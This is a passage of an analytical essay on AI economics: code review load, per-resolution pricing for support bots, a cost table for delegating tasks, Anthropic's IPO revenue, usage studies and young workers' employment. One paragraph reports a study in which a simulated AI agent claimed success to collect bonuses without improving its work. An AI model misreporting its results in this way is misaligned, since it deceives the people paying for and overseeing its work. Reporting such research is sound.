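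The best evidence on what happens when AI output grows comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that set out to double its programmers' output. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they go in, grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author.

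This supports the claim that AI can produce work faster than people can check it. The company coped mainly by having AI tools review more of the changes. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which gives no sign of the hidden damage that Catalini and colleagues expect. But He and colleagues warn that reversals are a rough measure that misses many defects, and Catalini and colleagues' theory is about defects that are slow to appear.

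Other evidence on review time is mixed. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking programmers' work. The median time a change spent in review was 441.5 percent longer when organisations' AI adoption was highest than when it was lowest. That time probably includes a lot of waiting, so people didn't necessarily spend five times as long reading. In public projects, however, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that changes by AI agents were merged faster than changes by people in every month studied. Fewer of the agents' changes got any review, which may partly explain the difference.

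AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce the work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 14 percent more comments per change and 10 percent more changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 82 percent of its 2,590 survey respondents had used AI to review code. Those who had were slightly more likely to find reviewing difficult, but interviews suggested that a heavy workload may lead people to use AI, so the AI may not have caused the difficulty.

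### Why outsourced work is attractive

A company that hires a freelancer or an outside call centre has already done much of the preparation for using AI. It has described the work, agreed on a price and decided how to tell whether the result is acceptable. The Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, was possible because each project had a written brief, a known price and a finished piece of work for comparison.

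The delegation rule leaves out the cost of telling the AI what to do. If explaining the two-hour task takes 20 minutes at $60 an hour, delegation costs $67 instead of $47. An employee may already know what the boss wants, so the boss may have no written description to give the AI. A client who has already written a brief for a freelancer can save money by reusing it.

The client may also be paying to check the freelancer's work. Suppose checking costs $105 whoever does the task, and the freelancer charges $120 and never fails. The freelancer's work costs the client $225 in total, while the AI's costs $132. An employer who trusts an experienced employee enough to skip the check would pay only $120, so keeping the employee would cost less than using the AI. The same task can so be worth automating for a company that outsources it but not for one that does it in-house. These figures assume the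 AI's errors are no harder to find than the freelancer's.

Customer service has a further advantage because, as Sacra's *Per-Resolution Pricing Aligns Incentives* notes, support systems already track whether a case closed and whether a person had to take over. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that AI sellers charge about $0.99 to $1.50 per resolved case, compared with $10 to $15 for a case handled by a person. The figures are rough, but buyers can compare them directly. A company that pays an outside call centre by the case also saves money from the first case it moves to AI, while a company with its own staff saves little until it can employ fewer people.

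### Paying for each resolved case

If a buyer and seller can count resolved cases, they can base a contract on that count. Intercom, a customer service software company, charges $0.99 for each conversation its AI agent, Fin, resolves. That is less than three minutes' pay for an average US customer service representative.

As Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom counts a resolution if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. The second kind, an "assumed resolution", includes cases where a frustrated customer gives up, and the company using Fin pays for those too. The company doesn't pay if Fin can't help and passes the case to a person, and Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

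Suppose Intercom's Fin handles 1,000 conversations. It solves the problem in 600, the customer gives up in 150, and 250 go to a person. At $0.99 for each conversation that doesn't go to a person, the bill is $742.50, of which $148.50 is for customers who gave up. Intercom would earn another $49.50 if it improved Fin enough to solve 50 of the cases that now go to a person, or if it made a person harder to reach and 50 more customers gave up.

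I know of no evidence that Intercom does this, and by default Fin hands customers who show frustration over to a person, which earns Intercom nothing. The company using Fin can also read the conversations or change supplier. But it too has reason to want few handovers, since each one takes up a representative's time. The customer with the problem knows whether Fin solved it but is not a party to the contract.

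Zendesk, a competitor, has a stricter definition. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a language model evaluates each conversation before the company charges for it, and cases that go to a person don't count. This should keep some conversations where the customer gave up from being counted as resolved. But Zendesk runs the model that determines whether it gets paid, and the model evaluates only the text of the conversation, so it can't detect whether a promised refund arrived.

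Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* says that the definition of a resolution "varies wildly" across the market, so buyers should be careful when comparing sellers' resolution rates or prices. Even so, payment per result is spreading. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* quotes a Zendesk executive who wants customers to think of AI agents as "a unit of labor".

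Research on contracts suggests that paying for results works only as well as the results are checked. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) simulated an AI agent that received a bonus whenever it claimed success. The agent collected the bonus, but its work did not improve. When the agent received the bonus only after a check confirmed success, the success rate rose from 54.4 to 63.2 percent, but the cost of checking every task reduced the return on investment.

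A buyer can spend less by checking only some answers. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes a contract in which an answer's length, which is free to measure, determines whether it is inspected. A seller may also check its own work to keep its customers, and *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models this incentive. The incentive should work best where customers eventually notice mistakes.

### The rule for four occupations

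The table applies the delegation rule to one task from each of the four example occupations. The workers' costs come from average US pay, and everything else is an assumption. The missed-error column includes only errors beyond those a person would make.

| Task | Worker | AI price | Checking | Redoing failures | Missed errors | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fixes a fault (2 hours) | $142 | $3 | $36 | $28 | $20 | $87 |
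| Representative answers an enquiry (10 minutes) | $3.73 | $0.69 | $0 | $1.12 | $0.50 | $2.31 |
| Payroll clerk prepares a payroll (4 hours) | $115 | $3 | $22 | $11 | $10 | $46 |
| Chief executive assesses an acquisition (40 hours) | $5,185 | $100 | $1,296 | $1,037 | $50,000 | $52,433 |

Payroll has the largest percentage saving. A clerk can compare the totals with last month's and with the bank statement in much less time than it takes to prepare the payroll, and most mistakes are cheap to correct. Customers therefore have a strong reason to buy AI for payroll, but labs have little reason to build it because payroll clerks' combined wages are small.

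When the AI does the developer's work, checking is the largest part of its cost. Automated tests reduce the checking, but someone still has to read the change and decide whether it belongs in the program. If reading it took 80 minutes instead of 30, the AI would cost slightly more than the developer.

The representative's task is so cheap that automating it saves almost no money to spend on checking. The AI costs an average of $0.69 per case, because the seller charges $0.99 only for the 70 percent of cases the AI resolves. Using it saves $1.42 per case, which would pay for less than four minutes of a representative's time to check the output. Employers will probably read a sample of conversations and otherwise rely on the seller's count of resolved cases.

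The chief executive's result depends almost entirely on the last assumption, a one-in-a-thousand extra chance of a $50 million mistake. Delegation would pay only if that extra chance were below about 1 in 18,000. Lijo's formula implies that a company would have to check roughly 54,000 decisions without finding a mistake to show that the error rate is that low, and no company makes that many acquisitions. Catalini and colleagues put corporate strategy among the kinds of work that are too expensive to audit, and warn that AI could seem to do it well by improving quarterly figures while the real failure stays hidden for years. A chief executive can still use AI to collect the facts and draft the assessment, because other people can check those parts before anyone makes the decision.

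## What lab revenue shows about who pays for which work

Of the four example occupations, only software development combines a large wage bill with work that is fairly easy to train for and easy enough to check. As a rough test of whether those forces matter, we can see if labs earn an unusually large share of their revenue from programming. The best evidence is from Anthropic, because it had to publish detailed accounts before listing on the stock market. OpenAI's figures come mostly from press reports.

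### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's annual revenue figures through 2025 are more reliable than its 2026 results because US rules require auditors to check the yearly accounts in a prospectus. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The 2026 results in the amended prospectus of November 2 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The table combines these sources with the nine-month totals in Sacra's *Anthropic*. Its figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 come from subtracting the known quarters from totals for longer periods.

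| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

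Run-rate revenue is a looser measure, because whoever calculates it chooses which recent weeks to scale up to a full year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July 2026 to $80 billion at the end of October. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, so the October estimate implies that sales picked up again after September.

Price cuts explain little of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. In its amended prospectus, the company estimated that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without these reductions, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives more weight to the models themselves. Users disliked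 several versions of Claude Opus that year, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

That explanation fits another figure from the prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models Anthropic had released within the previous six months brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue. Customers move quickly to whichever model does their work best, so a lab that falls behind on that work can lose sales within months.

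### A few thousand large customers

Anthropic divides its revenue into usage fees, which rise with the amount of work the models do, and subscriptions. In the first nine months of 2026, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79 percent, and subscriptions $6.9 billion. Because some of the subscriptions are business plans, 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the prospectus, concludes that individuals must account for less than a fifth of revenue, and perhaps much less.

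Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large customers. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 26 percent came from smaller customers, who paid roughly $230 each, based on Sacra's count of about 40 million.

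The five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of more than $1.6 billion each, though none supplied more than 10 percent. Their share seems to be falling. It was 21 percent in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29 percent in the first half of the year.

Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers it had a year ago, excluding individual subscribers, now spend about nine times as much. In June, the research firm PitchBook (2026) had estimated this figure at 140 percent, with an upper bound of 170. Outside estimates of a private lab's finances, including OpenAI's, can be very wrong.

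Businesses can buy Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where they already rent computing and storage. These marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from about 11 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024, 47 percent in 2025 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026. Fried (2026) points out in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that the three cloud companies are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors.

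None of these figures show what work customers are buying. An entry for a software company might cover use by its own programmers or by a customer service bot it sells to hundreds of retailers.

### How much of the money is for coding

Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes, tests and debugs software, as a research preview in February 2025. The investment firm InterCapital puts Claude Code's run-rate revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic's total run rate that February was $14 billion, so Claude Code made up about 18 percent of it.

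That share leaves out much of what customers pay for coding. Many programmers use Claude through other companies' products, such as Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI whose maker buys access to models through their APIs. Press reports in the summer of 2025 attributed more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue to two customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. That revenue came from programming but not from Claude Code. The share also leaves out payments from companies that build their own coding agents on Claude and from programmers who paste code into an ordinary chat.

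The coding share could easily have been twice as large as the Claude Code share. For example, if Cursor and GitHub Copilot still supplied 15 percent of revenue in February 2026, they and Claude Code together would have made up about a third. Some people use Claude Code to write documentation or analyse files, so counting all of its revenue as coding overstates the coding share, but this error is smaller.

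Anthropic's prospectus better shows how much revenue a heavy user of coding agents brings in. In the third quarter of 2026, employees on its Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The top 5 percent of Claude Code users on the same plan cost about 20 times as much (极客公园), or up to about $1,500 a month and $18,000 a year.

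At average US pay, $1,500 buys about 21 hours of a software developer's time, and $75 buys about two and a half hours of a payroll clerk's. An employer who pays $1,500 a month for one programmer's use must believe that it saves at least half a week of work a month, or that it produces software worth having for some other reason. The comparison exaggerates the gap between coding and other work because it compares the heaviest coding users with average users in the other group. Nobody can use it to calculate coding's share of revenue without knowing what a typical Claude Code user spends.

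Claude Code runs up large bills partly because each task can use many tokens. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe uses a few hundred. An agent fixing a bug may read dozens of files, edit several, run the tests and start again when they fail, and the customer pays for every step. Sacra notes that spending can therefore grow even if the number of users doesn't. A dollar of revenue from coding may also take more computing to earn than a dollar from chat, so revenue alone doesn't show which is more profitable.

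Other office work shows signs of catching up with software work. In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, which does for documents and business applications roughly what Claude Code does for software. The company told investors that customers were adopting Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application, which will make it even harder to separate spending by type of work.

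Lorica doubts that the growth in coding will carry over to other work. Developers have been unusually keen to try AI, and a company's first customers often don't resemble later ones. Cheaper software may also lead companies to build more of it, whereas faster claims processing may leave insurers with less work. I find the second point more persuasive, since an insurer doesn't get more claims when processing them becomes cheaper.

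Coding customers, too, can switch suppliers. Cursor based its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese lab Moonshot, whose models anyone can download and customise. Customers may also leave when a lab starts competing with them. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. Spellbook was still paying for AI to do legal work, but Anthropic's accounts would show only the lost revenue.

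### OpenAI's consumers and Google's other businesses

OpenAI has a much larger audience than Anthropic but appears to earn less. In February 2026, more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, but only 50 million were paying consumer subscribers, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. At $10 to $20 a month, 50 million subscribers would pay $6 billion to $12 billion a year. Anthropic collected more than twice the higher figure from its 11,900 largest customers.

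In October 2026, the *Financial Times* lowered its estimate of OpenAI's annualized revenue from about $68 billion to $50 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially*, attributes the error to a miscalculation. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, from the same month, says instead that someone had adjusted the higher figure upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

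This difference in accounting affects any comparison of the two labs' revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model on a cloud marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20. A lab that counts the full sale reports $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while one that counts only what it receives reports $80 of revenue. Anthropic counts the full sale and includes partners' fees in its sales and marketing costs, which came to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Almost half its sales go through marketplaces, so its lead over OpenAI would look smaller if both labs counted only what they receive.

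Even so, businesses probably matter more to OpenAI's revenue than its reputation as a consumer company suggests. Willison argues that OpenAI and Anthropic found a product people would pay well for only when they began selling agents (Codex at OpenAI, Claude Code and Cowork at Anthropic). In April 2026 both labs released new models at higher API prices. They also moved large business customers, who usually sign for a year, from heavily discounted plans to those prices, so they probably expected their best customers to stay.

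Codex's revenue is unclear, and even a full set of accounts might not show it, because OpenAI sells Codex partly through ChatGPT subscriptions. If a programmer pays $20 a month and uses the subscription for both Codex and holiday planning, any division of the $20 is a bookkeeping choice. Claude Code presents the same problem, since Anthropic includes it in some subscriptions.

OpenAI has also begun testing ads in ChatGPT's free version and in Go, its cheap subscription. Advertisers pay for users' attention, largely regardless of whether those users are preparing a payroll or asking about a rash. Advertising therefore gives a lab a reason to be useful for things nobody is paid to do. Anthropic sells no advertising and has promised to keep Claude ad-free.

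Google depends even less on selling AI for work. Its advertising business, one of the world's largest, can fund AI long before the AI covers its own costs. Its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, and the company can build the same models into its search engine, office software, phones and browser. When an employee asks Gemini to summarise a document in Google's office software, the employer may be paying for it through a subscription it would have bought anyway, so Google's revenue is a poor guide to which work its models do.

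Google also profits when customers use Anthropic's models instead of its own, because it resells Claude, owns part of Anthropic, and has a hosting contract with the company worth about $121 billion.

### Do different customers lead to different training?

A lab that depends on business customers has an obvious reason to train its models for business tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges doing so. 极客公园 reports that the company's prospectus describes its research priorities, product plans and sales teams as organised around business use. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* notes that Anthropic has also stayed out of some consumer markets, declining to build image generators, AI browsers or shopping tools. EMARKETER expected only 5.4 percent of US internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30 percent for ChatGPT and 21.8 percent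 for Gemini.

Anthropic records the cost of serving free users as sales and marketing, because it hopes they will recommend Claude at work. Developers' recommendations are especially valuable because their colleagues trust their judgement of technical tools. A programmer might try Claude at home, persuade a manager to buy it for the team, and eventually help connect it to the company's whole system for producing software. Anthropic therefore has a reason to please developers beyond what they spend themselves.

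Scarce computing also gives Anthropic a reason to give extra computing to customers who pay by usage rather than to subscribers on a flat fee. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, though it doesn't explain in the prospectus how it divides the supply. The shortage also raised its costs in the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than its long-term ones, and its revenue per dollar of computing and infrastructure fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

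OpenAI's behaviour is evidence against a strong link between who a lab's customers are and what it trains its models to do. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of chatbot users, yet it released its own coding agent within about two months of Anthropic's Claude Code. Its GDPval test also covers professional work. Companies often buy from both labs and move work between them as new models come out, so the two compete for much the same tasks. They differ more clearly in what else OpenAI does, such as advertising.

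Anthropic's high coding revenue doesn't show whether the company trained its models for code because developers were paying, or whether developers paid because the models were already good at code. Labs would also have reason to favour programming even if outside demand were weaker, because it is easy to score and useful inside the lab. High coding revenue is consistent with all of these explanations.

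### What companies say they spend on

Surveys of buyers can divide spending by department, which labs' accounts don't do. The best known comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In late 2025, the firm estimated that coding accounted for a little over half of what companies spent on AI products for particular departments. IT, marketing, customer service and other departments each accounted for a much smaller share.

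Menlo has an interest in presenting coding as a large market, since Anthropic leads in it. Its estimate also excludes general assistants that every department shares. If an employer buys ChatGPT for all its staff, the part that payroll clerks use doesn't count as spending on payroll. Coding probably accounts for less than half of business spending on AI, though what Anthropic's customers pay per user also suggests that businesses spend heavily on it.

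Other evidence suggests that companies aren't sure what they are getting for their spending on AI. Bain, a consulting firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40 percent had cut costs by less than 10 percent after investing in AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). An early Anthropic investor told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spend on Claude. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

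A cost saving below 10 percent can still be worthwhile, and Bain's measure misses customers who buy AI to produce more. But if many buyers have overestimated the benefit, some of the revenue in early 2026 came from experiments that they will cut back. Anthropic's large customers can often cut back quickly, because many pay by usage and have made no multiyear commitment. Anthropic's revenue still rose in the third quarter, though more slowly than before.

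### From revenue to labour

No lab reports revenue by occupation, and a customer who pays for AI doesn't necessarily need fewer people. An employer who spends $18,000 a year on one developer's use of Claude Code is spending about 12 percent of the average developer's salary, in addition to paying the developer. If the developer finishes more projects, the employer has spent more on software without replacing anyone.

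A small part of Anthropic's revenue has little to do with work. The company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model.

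Companies also still spend far less on AI than on people. About half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter those customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on Anthropic. Anthropic puts the value of the world's knowledge work at $40 trillion, and its revenue for the year to September was less than 0.1 percent of that.

For software developers, though, revenue already looks large compared with the estimate in the earlier profit table. That table assumed models did 20 percent of US developers' work and labs charged a tenth of the saving, for revenue of $5 billion a year. If Claude Code has kept its 18 percent share, it alone now brings in about $12 billion a year, based on third-quarter sales.

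Several things could explain the difference. Many of the customers are outside the United States. Labs may be charging more than a tenth of the saving, which is plausible for a tool with few equally good rivals. Companies may be commissioning software that they would never have paid people to write. Or models may be doing much more than 20 percent of developers' work. Only this last explanation would directly reduce the need for developers.

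The accounts show almost nothing about the other three occupations. Customer service probably brings in substantial revenue, but much of it reaches labs through software companies such as Intercom. A payroll clerk who uses Claude to check a time sheet and a chief executive who asks it to summarize an acquisition both appear, if at all, as Enterprise users who cost less than $75 a month, even though an hour of the chief executive's time costs more than four times as much as an hour of the clerk's.

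## Which work AI is used for, and what has happened to employment

Anthropic's accounts show what customers pay for Claude, and a separate series of reports, the Anthropic Economic Index, gives some information about what they use it for. These reports and payroll records help test whether AI is used first for work that pays well or for work that is easy to check.

### What people and businesses use Claude for

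For its reports of September 2025, January 2026 and March 2026, Anthropic drew random samples of a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat application, and a million exchanges from its API. Claude read each record, matched it to an O*NET task and classified how the user worked with the model. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task and does little more than send corrections, and as augmentation if the user asks for explanations, develops the work together with Claude, or wants comments on a draft.

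Programming is the most common use in both samples. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 36 percent of chat conversations and 44 percent of API exchanges in August 2025. These occupations employ about 4 percent of US workers. In November, the shares were 34 and 46 percent (Anthropic, January 2026). The most common single task was correcting software errors, at 6 percent of chat conversations and a tenth of API exchanges.

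Office and administrative tasks were the second most common type in the API sample, at 10 percent in August and 13 percent in November. Businesses used Claude to sort email, process invoices and schedule meetings. Management tasks made up only about 3 percent of either sample in August, although managers are about 7 percent of US workers.

Businesses mostly use AI to automate tasks. In the first API sample, Appel and colleagues classified 77 percent of exchanges as automation and 12 percent as augmentation, while chat conversations divided about evenly between the two. This is partly because a company that connects Claude to its billing system usually wants the answer to go straight to the customer. Automated help with payments and billing is common in the API data, which is one reason customer service representatives rank high on Anthropic's measure of how much of a job Claude already does.

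Automation has not risen steadily since then. On Claude.ai, the automated share of conversations rose from 41 percent in January 2025 to 49 percent in August, then fell to 45 percent in November. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) found that the automated share of API exchanges had fallen sharply by February. This may be partly because more of the API sample came from Claude Code, whose users often redirect it while it works. Claude Code also breaks one programming job into many small calls, and Anthropic counts each call separately, so the API percentages are shares of exchanges, not of money or working time.

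These samples have other biases. Claude attracts programmers, which partly explains the large share of coding. The API data leave out businesses that buy Claude through cloud marketplaces, which account for nearly half of Anthropic's sales, and the first API sample covered customers responsible for only about half of the direct traffic. Claude also classifies the data, and different versions of it give somewhat different results.

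### The pay attached to tasks

Anthropic estimates the value of the work by assigning each task the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it. On Claude.ai, the average wage assigned to tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90 by February 2026, still well above the average of about $33.50 for all US employees.

The fall is weak evidence about whether AI is used more for higher-paid work. Personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent of chat use between November and February, and many of the new users asked about sports results or the weather. Programming was also moving from chat to the API, where the average wage attached to tasks rose. Neither change means that businesses lost interest in expensive work.

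Pay seems to affect how much AI people use on a task. For each extra $10 in a task's hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus, then Anthropic's most capable and expensive class of model, rose by 1.5 percentage points among paying chat users and 2.8 points in the API. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that work conversations used about twice as many tokens when the task came from the best-paid third of occupations as when it came from the worst-paid third. Marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

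Anthropic attributes 44 percent of the relationship between pay and token use to differences in the kind of output people want. Better-paid occupations more often need things that take many tokens to produce, such as apps. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about one-twentieth as many tokens.

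In the best-paid third, users also wrote about one and a half times as many messages per conversation. So more computing came with more human involvement, which looks more like augmentation than replacement. However, a typical Claude Code session that produces a blog post has a single instruction from a person, compared with 13 rounds of messages in a typical chat that does the same.

### Success rates and task length

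For the January 2026 report, Claude also estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and whether the conversation had succeeded. In API use, the success rate fell from around 60 percent for tasks of less than an hour to about 45 percent for tasks of five hours or more. A line fitted to the data crosses 50 percent at 3.5 hours.

Chat users did better on long tasks. Their success rate fell so slowly as tasks got longer that the fitted line would reach 50 percent only for tasks of about 19 hours, though this extrapolates well beyond most of the data. A chat user can break a long task into parts and correct mistakes along the way. The API sample contains single exchanges, so it cannot show whether a later attempt fixed the problem.

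The success rates are likely to be higher than they would be for all tasks of the same length, because people choose what to bring to Claude and probably avoid tasks they expect it to fail at. A better model might not raise the rates, because users may give it harder work. The figures come from November 2025, and Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic compared those judgements with human ratings on only a small set of conversations.

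Programming leads AI use even though Claude rated 61 percent of requests for help with software development as successful, compared with 78 percent of requests about everyday personal matters. Part of the explanation is that a programmer can run the code and see many of the failures within minutes. Under the delegation rule, a higher failure rate (q) is tolerable when checking (v) takes little effort and few errors get through (m).

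Anthropic also estimated which jobs AI can take over by weighting each task by its success rate and by how much of the worker's time it fills. Data entry workers ranked near the top even though Claude was handling only two of their nine tasks, because one of those two, reading documents and entering their data, takes up most of the day. Microbiologists ranked lower than a simple count of tasks would suggest because they spend much of their time working with laboratory equipment.

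### Whether customers respond to price

API customers pay by the token, so some tasks cost them much more than others. Appel and colleagues used these differences to study whether price affects what businesses automate. For each O*NET task, they compared the average cost of an exchange with the task's share of all exchanges.

Across broad groups of occupations, a 1 percent higher cost went with about 3 percent more use of Claude. Computing tasks, for example, cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks but were far more common. Programming costs more because it requires long inputs and outputs, and it is also what Claude's customers most want done. So the pattern does not mean that raising prices would increase demand.

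The researchers then compared tasks within the same occupational group, adjusting for how people worked with Claude on each task. In this comparison, a 1 percent higher cost was associated with 0.29 percent less use. If this relationship held when prices fell, halving the cost of a task would raise its use by about 22 percent, and customers would spend roughly 39 percent less on it. A lab would therefore have little reason to cut prices just to get more of the same work.

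That conclusion needs care because the study compares different tasks at one time, without any change in prices, and tasks that cost more may differ in ways the adjustments miss. A lab could also lose far more business if a rival charged less for an equally good model, which the study does not measure. Still, the small response fits the delegation rule, in which the price of the AI is usually a minor part of the cost of using it.

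Access to information may matter more than price. Appel and colleagues found that a 1 percent longer input was associated with only a 0.38 percent longer output, so doubling the material a customer supplies is associated with about 30 percent more output. An agent working on software can usually find what it needs in the company's code repository, while an agent planning how to win back an important client may need to know things that only the salesperson remembers. Programming therefore benefits from accessible information as well as easy checking, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes to its lead.

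### What ChatGPT users do

Programming looks much less important in OpenAI's data. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, classified messages from consumer accounts and found that 4.2 percent were about programming. By June 2025, about 73 percent of messages had nothing to do with work. Among work-related messages, writing was the most common use, at around 40 percent, and much of it was improving text the user had already written.

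To measure use, OpenAI's researchers counted messages, while Anthropic counted conversations or API exchanges. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, the API and programs such as GitHub Copilot, where much professional programming happens. But it covered a far broader public than Anthropic's, as ChatGPT had reached about a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025. In November 2025, 46 percent of Claude.ai conversations were for work.

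Writing is a popular use of ChatGPT even though it is hard to score in training. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email knows what the email should say and can check the result in seconds. The ChatGPT data therefore support the idea that the effort of checking affects use, but not the idea that people use AI mainly for work that labs can score automatically.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

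Usage data cannot show whether employers need fewer people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026) is the most closely watched study of that question. It uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six US workers, to compare employment by age and by how exposed each occupation is to AI. The exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues.

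The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three researchers work, updates the results monthly using much the same method. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a sample of 25,000 firms that used ADP for payroll throughout the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, these firms employed 4.6 million people with a recorded occupation. Keeping the same firms throughout prevents a change of payroll provider from looking like a change in employment, but it leaves out new companies and those that closed.

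Since ChatGPT's release, employment across all ages has grown slightly more slowly in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, at 1.1 percent a year compared with 2.0 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0 percent in the least exposed. These workers made up only 7.4 percent of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the total.

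In the revised paper, the gap for young workers is 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the rest. If it had also risen 10 percent in the exposed occupations, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 they started with. They have 89, which is 19 percent fewer.

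Employers mostly made this adjustment by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in the company's technical hiring, where junior positions now make up a smaller share. Base pay has changed little in the ADP data, although the data exclude bonuses and stock.

The pattern depends on how people use AI. The Stanford lab grouped occupations by the share of Claude use that Anthropic classifies as automation. Employment of young workers fell or grew more slowly in occupations where that share was higher. The share classified as augmentation had no clear relationship with employment.

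In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also report that young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained in occupations that depend more on practice and mentorship. This fits the argument about training, since for the first kind of knowledge, labs have a great deal of text to train on and can more easily write down what a correct answer should contain.

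The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computing occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before many people used generative AI. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the exact method.

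Other studies disagree about the cause. According to the Stanford lab's review, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar difference between age groups, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. The Budget Lab at Yale, which uses a national household survey, found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. AI may well be reducing junior hiring, but these studies do not establish by how much.

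### Growth in occupations that AI can help with

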